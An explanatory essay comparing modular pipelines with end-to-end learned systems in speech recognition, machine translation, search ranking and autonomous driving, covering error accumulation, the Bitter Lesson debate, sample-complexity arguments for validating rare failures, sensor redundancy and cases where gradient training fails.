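# Why some engineering fields kept modular pipelines while others went end to end

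## What modular and end-to-end systems are, and how four fields changed

Engineers first built systems for speech recognition, machine translation, search ranking and autonomous driving as sequences of components, each handling one step of the task. Learned models have since replaced many of those components. In some products, one neural network now does the whole task, from raw input to final output. Others still use a sequence of components, with learning inside individual components or across them. The four fields changed at different speeds and to different extents, and engineers still disagree about why.

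### Parts, interfaces and training

A module is a part of a system that has a defined job, input and output, and that engineers can build, test or replace separately. An interface is the form in which one module passes information to the next, such as a phoneme, a list of objects or a score. A modular pipeline is a chain of modules, each passing its output to the next. People who work on speech translation, voice assistants and search usually call it a cascade.

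Older speech recognisers are a good example of a modular system. *An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) describes their three main components. An acoustic model matched slices of audio, typically ten milliseconds long, to phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. A pronunciation model joined the phonemes into words, and a language model rated how likely a given phrase was. In early systems, engineers optimised the three independently. If the recogniser kept getting a surname wrong, someone could add the surname to the pronunciation dictionary without changing the other components.

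A neural network is a very long formula containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Training it requires examples paired with the right answers. The network produces an output, and a program measures how far that output is from the right answer. The program then works backward from the output to the input, calculating whether a small increase in each adjustable number would have raised or lowered the error, and moves each number slightly in the direction that lowers it. Over enough examples, the error falls. Nobody specifies what the numbers in the middle should stand for.

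The backward calculation works only if every step it passes through responds gradually, so that a slight change in the input makes a slight change in the output. This matters for pipelines because a firm decision, such as "the word was *ride*", stays the same as its input changes and then switches abruptly, so the error signal cannot get past it.

End-to-end training means adjusting all the learned parts together to reduce the error of the final output. A monolithic model is one network from raw input to final output, with no interface that people designed. The first is a way of training and the second is a kind of model, and confusing them leads to a lot of muddled argument.

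### "End to end" describes the training

How engineers train a system's parts is a separate question from what the system exposes between input and output. Dragomir Anguelov, who leads AI foundations at the self-driving company Waymo, drew this distinction in a March 2025 podcast interview, TWIML AI's *Waymo’s Foundation Model for Autonomous Driving with Drago Anguelov*. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that he called "end-to-end" a training strategy, not an architecture. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," he said. He added that a few large components had worked best for Waymo, and that the industry had not agreed on whether one is the right number.

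*Limits of End-to-End Learning* (Glasmachers, 2017) made this point before the interview. It defined end-to-end learning as gradient-based training (the backward procedure above) applied to a system as a whole, and assumed that the system would consist of modules. Glasmachers also noted that a designer can label a module "vision", but nothing in joint training forces the module to learn vision and only vision. Checking whether it has done so is hard.

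The usual way to train a system jointly and keep a readable intermediate output is to pass learned vectors (lists of numbers) between components along with that output. *Speech Translation and the End-to-End Promise* (Sperber and Paulik, 2020) describes this for systems that turn speech in one language into text in another. A written transcript is a series of firm word choices, so it blocks the error signal. But the network that writes the transcript also computes vectors on the way to each word, and these can change gradually, so the error signal can pass through them. When the translation component receives the vectors, the whole system can train together, and people can still read the transcript. Waymo's commercial system works on a similar principle. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), learned vectors connect its components, and the model also produces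 explicit objects and road elements for safety checks.

A weakness of this arrangement is that the next part no longer acts on exactly what people read. The transcript could be perfect while the vectors contain something odd, or the other way round.

Vectors and transcripts are both intermediate representations, which are whatever a system holds between input and output. A monolithic model has them too, but no one chose their form or can easily read them.

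Usage of "end to end" is inconsistent, and Anguelov's is only one of several. Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues (2023), in *End-to-End Speech Recognition*, complain that the term "lacks distinction in many ways" and list eight things it might mean. These include training all the parts towards one objective, merging the parts into a single model, and doing without outside knowledge such as a pronunciation dictionary. In driving, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, call the term "increasingly overloaded" and count a system as end to end if its learned parts are optimised for the final driving behaviour, however much structure it keeps. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) uses the narrow sense, in which a single learned module replaces all the others. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) uses "modular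 end-to-end" for systems that mix the two approaches.

Two companies can therefore both advertise "end-to-end" driving and mean quite different machines.

### Four grades

Taking the two questions together gives a rough scale with four grades.

1. Hand-written stages. People write the rules inside each module. Translation worked like this until the 1990s, with bilingual dictionaries and manually written grammar rules.
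2. Separately trained stages. Each module learns from data, but towards its own target and often from its own data. The recogniser that Schalkwyk describes belongs here.
3. Jointly trained stages with readable interfaces. One final error adjusts all the learned parts, and people can still inspect what passes between them, or at least a readable version of it. Waymo's system is the clearest commercial example.
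4. A monolithic model. One network runs from raw input to final output and people designed no interface inside it.

Real systems fall between the grades or span more than one. Sperber and Paulik describe a range of designs for speech translation, from the loose cascade to the direct model. One intermediate design keeps the cascade but passes on several candidate transcripts instead of only the best one. A monolithic model can also be followed by a validation layer, a separate component that checks each proposed output and can block it. Adding this layer makes the product as a whole partly modular again without changing the network.

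Replacing hand-written rules with learned components is a separate change from replacing a modular pipeline with an end-to-end system, though people often conflate the two. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026), for instance, describes driving as moving from "modular rule-based pipelines" to end-to-end learning, as if modular systems were always rule-based. It mentions a few paragraphs later that the modules may themselves use machine learning.

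Translation research took the two steps roughly a quarter of a century apart, first learning from data and then going end to end. *Progress in Machine Translation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of learning translation from data to 1990. The statistical systems that followed learned from large collections of translated text, but they still consisted of manually designed components: one model for translating words and phrases, one for fluency in the target language, and one for word order. The first end-to-end neural translation models arrived in 2014.

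Speech recognition changed in a similar way. Deep networks first replaced the older statistical methods inside the acoustic model and the language model. Prabhavalkar and colleagues note that the pipeline around these models stayed the same.

### What happens to errors along a chain

The standard complaint against pipelines is that errors accumulate. Suppose a system has three stages, and each gives the right output 95% of the time when its input is right. If the errors are independent, any error makes the final answer wrong, and later stages never repair earlier mistakes, the system is right 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of the time. For the whole system to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to reach about 98.3%.

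If the stages don't fail independently, the system's accuracy can fall only slightly but can rise more. When the three stages never fail on the same case, their failures add up to 15% and the system is right 85% of the time. When they all fail on the same cases (the same noisy recordings, say), it is right 95% of the time.

The ability of later stages to repair earlier errors matters more. If a stage given a wrong input still produced a right output half the time, because the context revealed the answer, the whole chain would be right about 92% of the time. Speech translation researchers have deliberately tried to achieve this kind of repair. Sperber and Paulik cite work that keeps the recognition and translation modules separate but adds artificial recognition errors to the translation module's training data, so that it learns to cope with them.

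Joint training can improve on the 86% in three ways. First, it can change which errors a stage makes. Guan and colleagues point out that a perception module may score well on a detection metric that has little to do with planning; joint training pushes the module to be accurate where accuracy affects what the car does. Second, it can fit later stages to the actual mistakes of earlier ones. Third, it can widen the interface between stages, so that a stage no longer has to output a single guess or discard information.

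Sperber and Paulik give an example of the last. In "this is my niece, Lucy", the speaker's intonation shows whether Lucy is the niece or the person listening, and Japanese needs a different sentence for each. A plain transcript loses the intonation, so a translator working from the transcript can only guess. A system that passes on more than the words may be able to choose the right sentence.

Joint training cannot restore what the microphone or camera never picked up, or supply examples that nobody collected. Sperber and Paulik observe that some jointly trained models still make early decisions that may be wrong, though in softer form. Engineers measure a monolithic model's accuracy as a single figure instead of multiplying three percentages, and that figure may be better or worse than 86%. The multiplication is therefore not evidence that end-to-end systems are more accurate.

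### When each field changed

*Towards End-to-End Speech Recognition with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Graves and Jaitly, 2014) described a network trained to turn audio into text with no phonetic step in between. On a standard test drawn from the *Wall Street Journal*, its word error rate (errors as a share of the words spoken) was 27.3% with no outside knowledge of language. The rate fell to 8.2% with a separate language model attached, so this landmark end-to-end system did much better with a module added back. Google released an end-to-end recogniser in its Gboard phone keyboard in March 2019, at first only on Pixel phones and only in American English.

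Translation moved faster. Baidu launched a neural Chinese-English system on 20 May 2015 and combined it with its existing statistical system (He, 2015, *Baidu Translate*). Wang and colleagues, who work at Baidu, call it the world's first large-scale deployment. They say neural translation took about one year to go from proposal to online service, while statistical translation took about 16. Google followed in September 2016, moving all of its Chinese-to-English traffic, some 18 million translations a day, to a single neural system (Le and Schuster, 2016, *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*). Slides from IWSLT (2017), a workshop on spoken language translation, give the expected time to launch as three years and the actual time as 13.5 months.

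Driving has the oldest end-to-end result of the four fields and one of the latest deployments. In the late 1980s, a network called ALVINN mapped road images to steering commands. PilotNet, a camera-to-steering network from the chip maker Nvidia, did the same on real roads with modern methods in 2016. Version 12 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, from 2024, is the first large commercial system that Nebot and Berrio Perez count as truly end to end.

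Search ranking has moved much less toward end-to-end systems. A classic engine retrieves candidate pages from an index, scores them and re-ranks the best. Many of the scores come from formulas or thresholds that engineers set by hand and can inspect. In 2022 Google researchers trained one network to take a query and output the identifier of a matching document, with no separate index, but they tested it on collections of at most a few hundred thousand documents. No general web search engine is publicly known to work this way.

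| Field | Classic stages | First notable end-to-end result | Early large deployment | Grade by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Acoustic model, pronunciation model, language model | Graves and Jaitly, 2014 | Google's Gboard, 2019 | Largely monolithic |
| Machine translation | Translation model, word-order model, language model | Neural encoder-decoder models, 2014 | Baidu, 2015; Google, 2016 | Monolithic for text; mixed for speech |
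| Search ranking | Retrieval, scoring, re-ranking | One network from query to document identifier, 2022 | None known for general web search | Separately trained stages beside hand-tuned signals |
| Autonomous driving | Perception, prediction, planning, control | ALVINN, late 1980s; PilotNet, 2016 | Tesla's version 12, 2024 | Jointly trained with readable interfaces (Waymo); closer to monolithic (Tesla) |

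The last column is a judgement, and its entry for driving is the least certain. Outsiders know Tesla's design mostly from what the company chooses to present, and Understanding AI suspects that Tesla and its British rival Wayve play down how modular their systems are. Waymo has been moving towards fewer and larger models, but its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) rules out a single black box and describes a validation layer that remains separate.

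There are three main explanations for why some fields went end to end and others kept modules. The first is that end-to-end learning wins wherever there is enough data and computing power, so a field that still has modules lacks enough of one or the other. The second is that splitting a task lets engineers use the data they already have and control rare failures, which would make modules worth keeping even in a field with plenty of data and computing power. The third is that modules survive for reasons outside the models, where somebody has to find and repair a fault, answer for it in public or in court, or buy the parts from different companies.

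## The view that end-to-end learning wins once data and computing power suffice

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to use ever more computation beat methods that rely on what people know about the task. Advocates of end-to-end systems often cite the essay in support of their view.

Sutton describes a recurring pattern. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a system, which helps at first, but the gains level off and the built-in knowledge starts to get in the way. A simpler method, based on search or learning, then overtakes theirs and keeps improving as computing gets cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in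 Go about 20 years later. In the 1970s DARPA, the US defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Entrants who built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost to those who used statistical methods that did much more computing.

Sutton's essay never mentions modules or end-to-end training, and its speech example fits the end-to-end view rather badly. The statistical methods that won in the 1970s grew into the three-part recognisers that Schalkwyk describes, so a field can learn Sutton's lesson and still build pipelines. His argument supports end-to-end systems only if we also assume that the boundaries between modules are themselves human knowledge of the kind he warns against. That seems fair for phonemes, which are a linguist's idea of what matters in speech, but it is less obvious for every boundary an engineer might draw. *AI Must Embrace Specialization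 via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts the bitter lesson but distinguishes knowing about a domain from specialising in it. It argues that designers of a protein-folding system will need to know less and less about proteins, but that the system still benefits from working only on proteins. A module could be specialised in the same way without containing anybody's theory of the task. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) criticises a cruder belief that it traces to the essay, "Scale Is All You Need", and argues that scaling alone is not enough.

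### The case from driving

Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, made a related argument in his 2017 essay "Software 2.0". Software 1.0 is code that people write. Software 2.0 is the adjustable numbers of a neural network, which a program finds after people have chosen the data and the goal. In *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a 2025 talk, Karpathy recalled seeing the second kind displace the first in Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. As the networks grew, the team deleted C++ code, including much of the code that combined images from different cameras and moments. He said the new kind of software "literally ate through the software stack". Replacing written code with networks does not by itself end a pipeline, and Karpathy also said in the talk that each kind of software has its advantages.

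Tesla later dropped the pipeline too. In the talk *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025), the company's head of AI, granted that the modular design was much easier to debug. His first objection was that it is hard to write down what people want. A car that brakes early for an obstacle is too slow, a car that brakes late is uncomfortable, and the right moment changes with speed and situation. He showed a car on a two-way road that could either drive through a large puddle or swing into the oncoming lane. Rules against both don't settle which one to break, and the sensible choice depends on how far ahead the road is visible. He also complained that the interface between perception and planning loses information, and he wanted the predictable response time of a single network. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he said that a modular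 system sounds nice on paper but that its "overall ceiling is quite low".

The puddle example is better evidence against hand-written formulas than against modules, because a separate planning module could learn the same trade-off from human drivers. Elluswamy's video clips show what Tesla's current system can do, but not what a modular system with the same data would have done.

Alex Kendall, the chief executive of Wayve, gives a more commercial reason for end-to-end learning in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. He says that when Wayve started in 2017, most companies split driving into components, engineered them largely by hand and relied on detailed maps. Wayve wants to supply many carmakers, whose vehicles carry different sensors and drive in different countries. Building a separate network for each would overload the company,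 so it spreads the cost of one large model across all of them. This works only if the model can handle situations that were not in its training data, which Kendall regards as the central problem of driving.

He concedes that his modular rivals also use deep learning inside their components, but he objects to the hand-designed interfaces between those components and thinks that hybrids of rules and learning often get "the worst of both worlds". He also says that Wayve can't rely on more data alone to eliminate errors. It has to design the network so that engineers can make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

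Underneath these arguments are three mechanisms, and they don't all count against the same thing.

### Substitute goals

A separately trained module is trained to meet a substitute target instead of the whole system's goal. One such target is the detection metric, which Guan and colleagues noted may have little to do with planning. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* (2021) calls these targets "human-selected intermediate criteria".

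Such a target can mislead in handwriting recognition. A typical program cuts a word or number into characters and then recognises each one. If engineers train the recogniser only on neatly cut characters, it won't learn to reject the badly cut ones it will also receive in use, such as the right half of a 4, which can look like a 1. Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio point out in *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks* that training on whole words fixes this, because accepting a fragment makes the word come out wrong.

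LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998), in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, measured the effect of training modules jointly in a system for pen computers. They first trained a recogniser on about 100,000 isolated characters, then trained it together with the module that interprets its output, using 3,500 whole words and a measure of error for the whole word. On 881 test words by other writers, the share of words read wrongly fell from 38% to 26% in one design and from 22.5% to 17% in another. When a dictionary of about 25,000 words limited the possible answers, the second design's error rate fell from 4.6% to 3.2%. Some of the gain may come from the extra 3,500 words rather than from joint training. Still, a fall of roughly a quarter to a third is large, and the system used the same modules before and after.

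So this mechanism is a reason to train modules together. It gives no reason to abolish them.

### Narrow interfaces

Just as a transcript loses a speaker's intonation, the intermediate representation in a driving pipeline can leave out information that later modules cannot recover, as *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) notes. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) traces some of this loss to thresholds and filters between modules. For example, if a detector reports only objects that score above 0.5, the planner receives no information about a possible pedestrian who scores 0.45.

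Suppose a speech recogniser must decide whether a word is *write* or *ride*. Based on the sound alone, *write* has a likelihood of 0.51 and *ride* has 0.49. The next stage uses the rest of the sentence, which is about horses, and favours *ride* by 0.8 to 0.2.

If the recogniser passes on only its best reading, the next stage receives *write*, and the system outputs A. If it passes on both readings with their scores, the next stage can multiply:

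- A: 0.51 × 0.2 = 0.102
- B: 0.49 × 0.8 = 0.392

B wins by nearly four to one. (Multiplying is correct if the context affects which word the speaker chose but not how that word sounds.)

Letting the second stage overrule the first whenever the context favours a different word wouldn't help. If the likelihoods from the sound had been 0.99 for *write* (A) and 0.01 for B, the products would have been 0.198 and 0.008, and *write* would have been the right answer despite the mention of horses. With this context, A should win only when its likelihood from the sound is above 0.8, but a second stage that receives only the word doesn't have that likelihood.

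The system that recovered B is itself a pipeline, though people often use examples like this against pipelines in general. It has two modules with separate jobs, which engineers could have trained separately. The only change is that the first module passes on two scored readings instead of one. The example therefore counts against narrow interfaces, but not against modules with wide ones.

In the June 2026 talk, Elluswamy accepted that engineers can attach probabilities to what passes between driving modules, but said he didn't think it worked very well in practice. He didn't explain why, but one difficulty is that a street contains many objects at once, whereas a sentence is a single string of words. If 20 objects have two possible readings each, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations. Passing 20 separate probabilities instead takes little computation, but it loses the connections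 between the objects, such as the fact that if one car is turning, the car behind it is probably braking.

Scores can't fix a deeper problem, which is that somebody still chose the list of items to be scored. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, a February 2026 version of the talk, Elluswamy (2026) described a car that waited while chickens crossed the road, including a straggler, and another that backed up and drove around geese that were standing still. Part of the cue was how the birds moved their legs, and he asked whether a modular system was supposed to have a chicken leg detector. Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, makes much the same point in Understanding AI's article, saying that nobody can list a set of variables sufficient for good driving. Yet Waymo addressed the problem with its learned vectors and kept the modules.

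### Parts that stop improving

The last mechanism is that more data improves learned modules but not hand-written ones. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Motion Planning and Control* warns that modules which cannot improve with data will eventually become the bottleneck.

If a chain has one hand-written stage that is right 95% of the time and one learned stage that is right 90% of the time, the system is right 85.5% of the time, assuming as before that errors are independent and that nothing repairs them. If more data raises the learned stage to 99%, the system reaches about 94%, but no amount of data can take it past 95% while the hand-written stage stays the same. Engineers can improve that stage too, but each gain takes more of their time, while the learned stage improves with data and computing that the company may be buying anyway.

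This mechanism is the closest to what Sutton wrote and to what Karpathy saw at Tesla. It is also the weakest argument against modules, because if every stage learns, each can keep improving with more data and computing power, even if engineers train them separately.

None of the three rules out a system with jointly trained modules and wide, learned interfaces. Anyone who prefers a monolithic model to such a system has to argue that any boundary people choose between modules will eventually reduce accuracy, however much information passes across it. Sutton's essay offers some support, since he wants designers to build in only methods for finding structure, not the structure they have already found. But he is extrapolating from chess, Go, speech and vision, and none of his cases compares a monolithic network with jointly trained modules.

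### The cheque reader of 1996

Engineers had built most of this middle option by the mid-1990s. LeCun and colleagues, then at AT&T Labs, designed a machine to read the amount on a bank cheque through a chain of modules:

1. A field locator finds rectangles on the cheque that might contain the amount and gives each a penalty, which is low if its position and size look right.
2. A segmenter cuts each rectangle into pieces of ink and lists the possible ways to group the pieces into characters.
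3. A neural network called LeNet-5 scores every candidate character against 95 printable symbols and a "rubbish" class for badly formed ones.
4. A grammar module removes strings that could not be an amount of money.
5. A final module picks the remaining string with the lowest total penalty.

The modules pass each other a graph of branching paths. Each path represents one interpretation and carries its penalties, so no module has to output a single answer before the last step. The penalties behave like negative logarithms of likelihoods, so adding them along a path is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods such as 0.49 and 0.8.

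The penalties also change gradually, which made joint training possible. The team set up the modules separately, then trained them together on images of whole cheques labelled only with the correct amount. Nobody had to mark where one digit ended and the next began.

Banks considered automatic reading worthwhile if a machine read half the cheques with no more than 1% errors and sent the rest to people. On a natural mixture of business and personal cheques, the system read 50% correctly, rejected 49% and got 1% wrong. On 646 machine-printed business cheques, it read 82% correctly, against 68% for its predecessor, both with a 1% error rate. NCR, a maker of banking equipment, built the system into its cheque-reading machines. A bank began using it in June 1996, and it later read millions of cheques.

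LeCun and colleagues credit this to a bigger recogniser with more training data, better use of the grammar, and the ease of testing and adjusting the hand-made parts. They call joint training's contribution "only minor", because they trained only a small subset of the adjustable numbers jointly. The handwriting experiment is much better evidence for joint training. The cheque reader shows that a pipeline with wide interfaces could work commercially.

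### What would count against the view

On this view, some fields still use pipelines only because they don't yet have enough data and computing power, and they will switch as both grow. Fields should go end to end in roughly the order in which they acquire enough of both. Within a field, any lead the pipeline has should shrink as the training data grows, and then reverse. Once a field has switched, engineers should not need to add modules back to gain accuracy.

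Advocates of this view can explain away any surviving pipeline by saying there is not enough data yet. Unless they name a date or an amount of data, nothing could show that they are wrong. Sutton gives neither and writes only of "the long run". His examples don't show how long that is, since success in Go came two decades after success in chess.

Kendall is sure that Wayve's current approach, scaled to the limit, would produce a car that can drive itself anywhere. But he adds that with unlimited training data such a system is just a lookup table, and that reaching that limit is not economically or technically feasible. A claim about the limit is therefore very weak evidence about which design is better, because a good pipeline might do equally well there. It is more useful to ask which design does better with the data that somebody can afford to collect, and theoretical results on how many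 examples a task requires bear directly on that question.

Karpathy has since proposed a condition that people can check. In a November 2025 restatement of Software 2.0, which Willison (2025) quotes, he names verifiability as the best predictor of what neural networks will take over. For a task to be verifiable, a system must be able to restart it, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic score for each. O'Reilly's *Software 2.0 Means Verifiable AI* reports his summary that traditional software easily automates what people can specify, while Software 2.0 easily automates what they can verify. A program can instantly compare a transcript with the correct one, but nobody can rerun a real crash, which helps explain why Tesla and Wayve both build simulators. The condition predicts which tasks networks will learn, but not whether one network will learn the whole task, because an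 automatic score is just as useful for training a set of modules jointly.

A better test would train both designs on increasing amounts of the same data. Say the pipeline's error rate is 10% and the end-to-end system's is 14% with a thousand hours of recordings, and these fall to 8% and 9% with ten thousand. The gap has shrunk from four points to one, which supports the view even though the pipeline is still ahead. If the gap stays at four points through several such increases, a shortage of data is no longer a good explanation for the pipeline's lead.

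A field that keeps its modules despite having plenty of data would be even harder to reconcile with this view. Web search looks like one, since Google has plenty of queries to learn from. Defenders of the view would have to say that computing is still too expensive to run a very large network on every query.

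## The view that splitting a task saves data and makes rare failures controllable

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company could test self-driving cars for years and record almost none. In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argued that when failures must be this rare, an end-to-end system can need exponentially more training examples than a modular one. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems.

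### How many examples a rare failure takes

Sample complexity is the number of examples a learning method needs to produce, with probability at least 1 − δ, a system that fails on at most a share ε of new cases. The definition includes δ because any method can produce a bad system from an unlucky draw of examples. If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.05, the sample complexity is the number of examples needed to make it at least 95% likely that the system fails on at most 1% of new cases.

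In classical learning theory, the number of examples needed is roughly the VC dimension divided by the failure rate ε, provided that one of the candidate systems is perfect. The VC dimension measures how flexible the set of candidates is, as the largest number of cases that they can label right or wrong in every possible combination. For a given set of candidates, halving the failure rate doubles the number of examples needed.

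That figure is for the worst case, and real tasks may need less data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua therefore turn to an easier job, checking an already trained system. Suppose engineers only want to know whether its failure rate is below ε or as high as 2ε. Even at 2ε, they would need 1/(2ε) cases on average to see one failure. With far fewer cases, they would usually see none and couldn't tell the two rates apart.

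For driving, the arithmetic is simple. If a car has a fatal crash with probability p per mile, its chance of covering N miles without one is (1 − p)^N, or about e^(−pN), which falls to 5% when pN is about 3. So N miles without a fatal crash show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/N. To show fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a company needs about 300 million miles without one. (The American death rate in 2024 was about 1.2 per 100 million miles.)

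In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone cannot supply this evidence before a car goes on sale. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* gives their figure as 275 million miles for a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

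The test is also easy to fail. A car with half the permitted rate of fatal crashes would have 1.5 on average in 300 million miles, so it would have only a 22% chance of finishing without one. A single fatal crash raises the required distance to about 470 million miles. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that any software update restarts the count. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) proposes a much stricter target of one death per billion hours of driving, which takes some 30 billion miles to demonstrate. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) estimates that a direct statistical test of perception alone would cost about €1.2 trillion, on the cheaper of two sets of rough assumptions.

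### Where the exponential gap comes from

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua get around this by describing a failure as several events that must all happen together. In their example, one module detects vehicles anywhere in the camera image and another responds only to vehicles in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. The car fails to respond only if a vehicle is in a dangerous position and the detector misses it.

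Suppose a vehicle is in a dangerous position in one case in 1,000, and the detector misses one vehicle in 1,000. If the detector is no worse at spotting dangerous vehicles than others, it misses a dangerous vehicle at most once in a million cases. Engineers can check each figure with several thousand examples, whereas checking the combined failure rate directly would take several million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua defend the assumption about the detector by arguing that a dangerous vehicle is close and so easier to see, and that unusual vehicles are more often at the side of the road than immediately in front.

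The general version allows some dependence between events. An event is *c-approximately independent* of earlier ones if their occurrence multiplies its probability by at most c. If T events each have probability p and meet this condition, the probability that they all happen is at most (cp)^T. With three events of probability one in a million and c = 1.1, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Several million examples are enough to measure each event's probability, but directly confirming the bound for all three together would take more than 10¹⁸ examples.

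The gap is exponential because each extra event, if it has probability p, multiplies the data needed for the direct check by roughly 1/p and barely changes the data needed for the separate checks.

The multiplication works in the opposite direction from the chain of three 95% stages, where one error was enough to spoil the answer. Here several things have to go wrong at once. A full system has both patterns, so failure probabilities multiply within a module and add up across modules. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that the whole system's failure probability is at most twice the sum of the modules' failure probabilities, plus the probability that the system fails even though every module worked. (The proof assumes that all the modules work at least half the time.)

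They expect that last term to be close to zero and give the example of a tyre suddenly exploding. This is the least convincing step. A large share of failures, including many serious ones, comes from the long tail of individually rare situations, and engineers may not have assigned every such situation to a module. In the case of Elluswamy's chickens, if nobody thought to define birds on the road, every module could meet its specification while the car drove into them.

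The paper's title is about training, but its proof concerns the number of examples needed to check a failure rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say only that training an end-to-end system is likely to need several orders of magnitude more examples than the check does. The proof also doesn't require the modules to be trained separately. It would apply equally well to a jointly trained system with readable detections if that system's errors were close enough to independent.

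### Two sensors and one shared cause

Redundancy is the most familiar use of this multiplication. Suppose a camera subsystem and a radar subsystem each miss an obstacle with probability 1 in 10,000, and the car brakes if either detects it. If their failures are independent, both miss it with probability 1 in 100 million. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both, such as heavy snow or the same mistake in both sets of training labels, both miss it with probability of about 0.01 × 1/10,000, or 1 in a million. Joint misses are then about a hundred times more likely than if failures were independent, and c is about 100 instead of 1.1.

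Engineers could measure the overlap by collecting cases where the camera fails and checking how often the radar fails too. To rule out an overlap above 1%, they would need about 300 camera failures with no radar failure among them, which means about 3 million cases in all. But by the 3/N rule, 3 million cases without a joint failure already show that joint failures are rarer than 1 in a million, so measuring the overlap saves no data. Splitting the task saves data only when engineers have reasons other than these measurements to believe the failures are unrelated, for instance that radar works in the dark and cameras don't.

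*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* relies on this kind of reasoning. Its target is 10 million hours between dangerous sensing failures. It proposes to validate a camera subsystem and a radar-and-lidar subsystem (lidar measures distance with laser light) to 10,000 hours each. Multiplying the hourly failure rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours, a tenfold margin. If roughly one failure in a thousand had a cause that affected both subsystems, that margin would be used up.

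Simulations show the same weakness. In *The Safety Shell* (2023), faults that affected both channels of two-channel driving systems clearly increased collisions, and a third channel helped the car keep operating. More recent safety designs still depend on similar assumptions. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) studies systems that back up a learned layer with a dependable safety layer, and notes that such designs normally assume certain independent components, such as lane detection, work correctly.

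Redundancy also increases false alarms, because a car that brakes when either subsystem reports an obstacle brakes for the false alarms of both. If each subsystem raises a false alarm in 1 case in 10,000, the car brakes needlessly in about 2 cases in 10,000.

### When training makes no progress

The second argument for splitting a task concerns training itself. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) studied the parity problem. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is whether a secret subset of those bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The network has to learn the rule from many strings paired with their answers.

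Suppose the secret bits are the second, fifth and seventh. A network that uses only the second and fifth is right half the time, the same as a network that uses none of them. Because finding some of the bits doesn't reduce the error, the error signal cannot guide training towards the answer.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a version of this. The gradient (the set of small changes that training makes to a network's numbers) is almost the same whichever subset is secret. Its variation across the possible subsets shrinks in proportion to their number, which is about a billion for 30 bits. This holds for any network design, so a larger network doesn't help. In their experiment, at around 30 bits, training made no visible progress beyond guessing.

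They then built a task with two stages. Each picture shows one line that slopes up or down, and the network receives k pictures and must say whether the number of downward lines is odd or even. One part of the network scores each picture, and another part combines the scores. Each stage is easy to learn alone, but when the team trained the network only on the final answer, it learned the task for one or two pictures and failed completely for three, even after 20,000 training steps. When they also supplied the slope of each line, it learned the task within 2,500 steps for every number of pictures they tried.

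Glasmachers found similar training failures in tasks that did not involve parity. He stacked several small modules, each of which only had to copy one of ten symbols through a narrow layer. Each added module made training take about ten times as long, and with five modules, eight runs out of ten had not succeeded after a billion gradient computations. He also stacked these modules on a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.3% accuracy. With two modules on top, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, no run learned anything.

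His other task was closer to driving. A robot on a small grid had to plan five moves ahead, using one module that predicted the result of a move and another that chose the moves. When he trained the modules together, they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the rest, the robot learned only to turn on the spot, which avoided penalties. Each module learned flawlessly when he trained it separately.

These results show that joint training can fail on a task whose parts are easy, but they give little evidence of how often it does. Glasmachers calls his examples "somewhat contrived", and his stacks had none of the shortcut connections that engineers now use to carry the error signal past layers. Parity is an extreme case because every bit matters and a partial answer does not help, whereas a speech recogniser that gets half the words right has a lower error than one that gets none. *Learning Boolean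 Circuits with Neural Networks* (2019) also proves that, for some kinds of input, gradient-based training does learn functions composed of many layers.

### Teaching the steps

Wies, Levine and Shashua proved in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (2022) that supervising intermediate steps can make an unlearnable task learnable. Their example was computing the parity of a secret subset containing half of the input bits. For 32 bits, there are about 600 million possible subsets of 16, and training on final answers alone gives no indication that a guess at the subset is nearly right.

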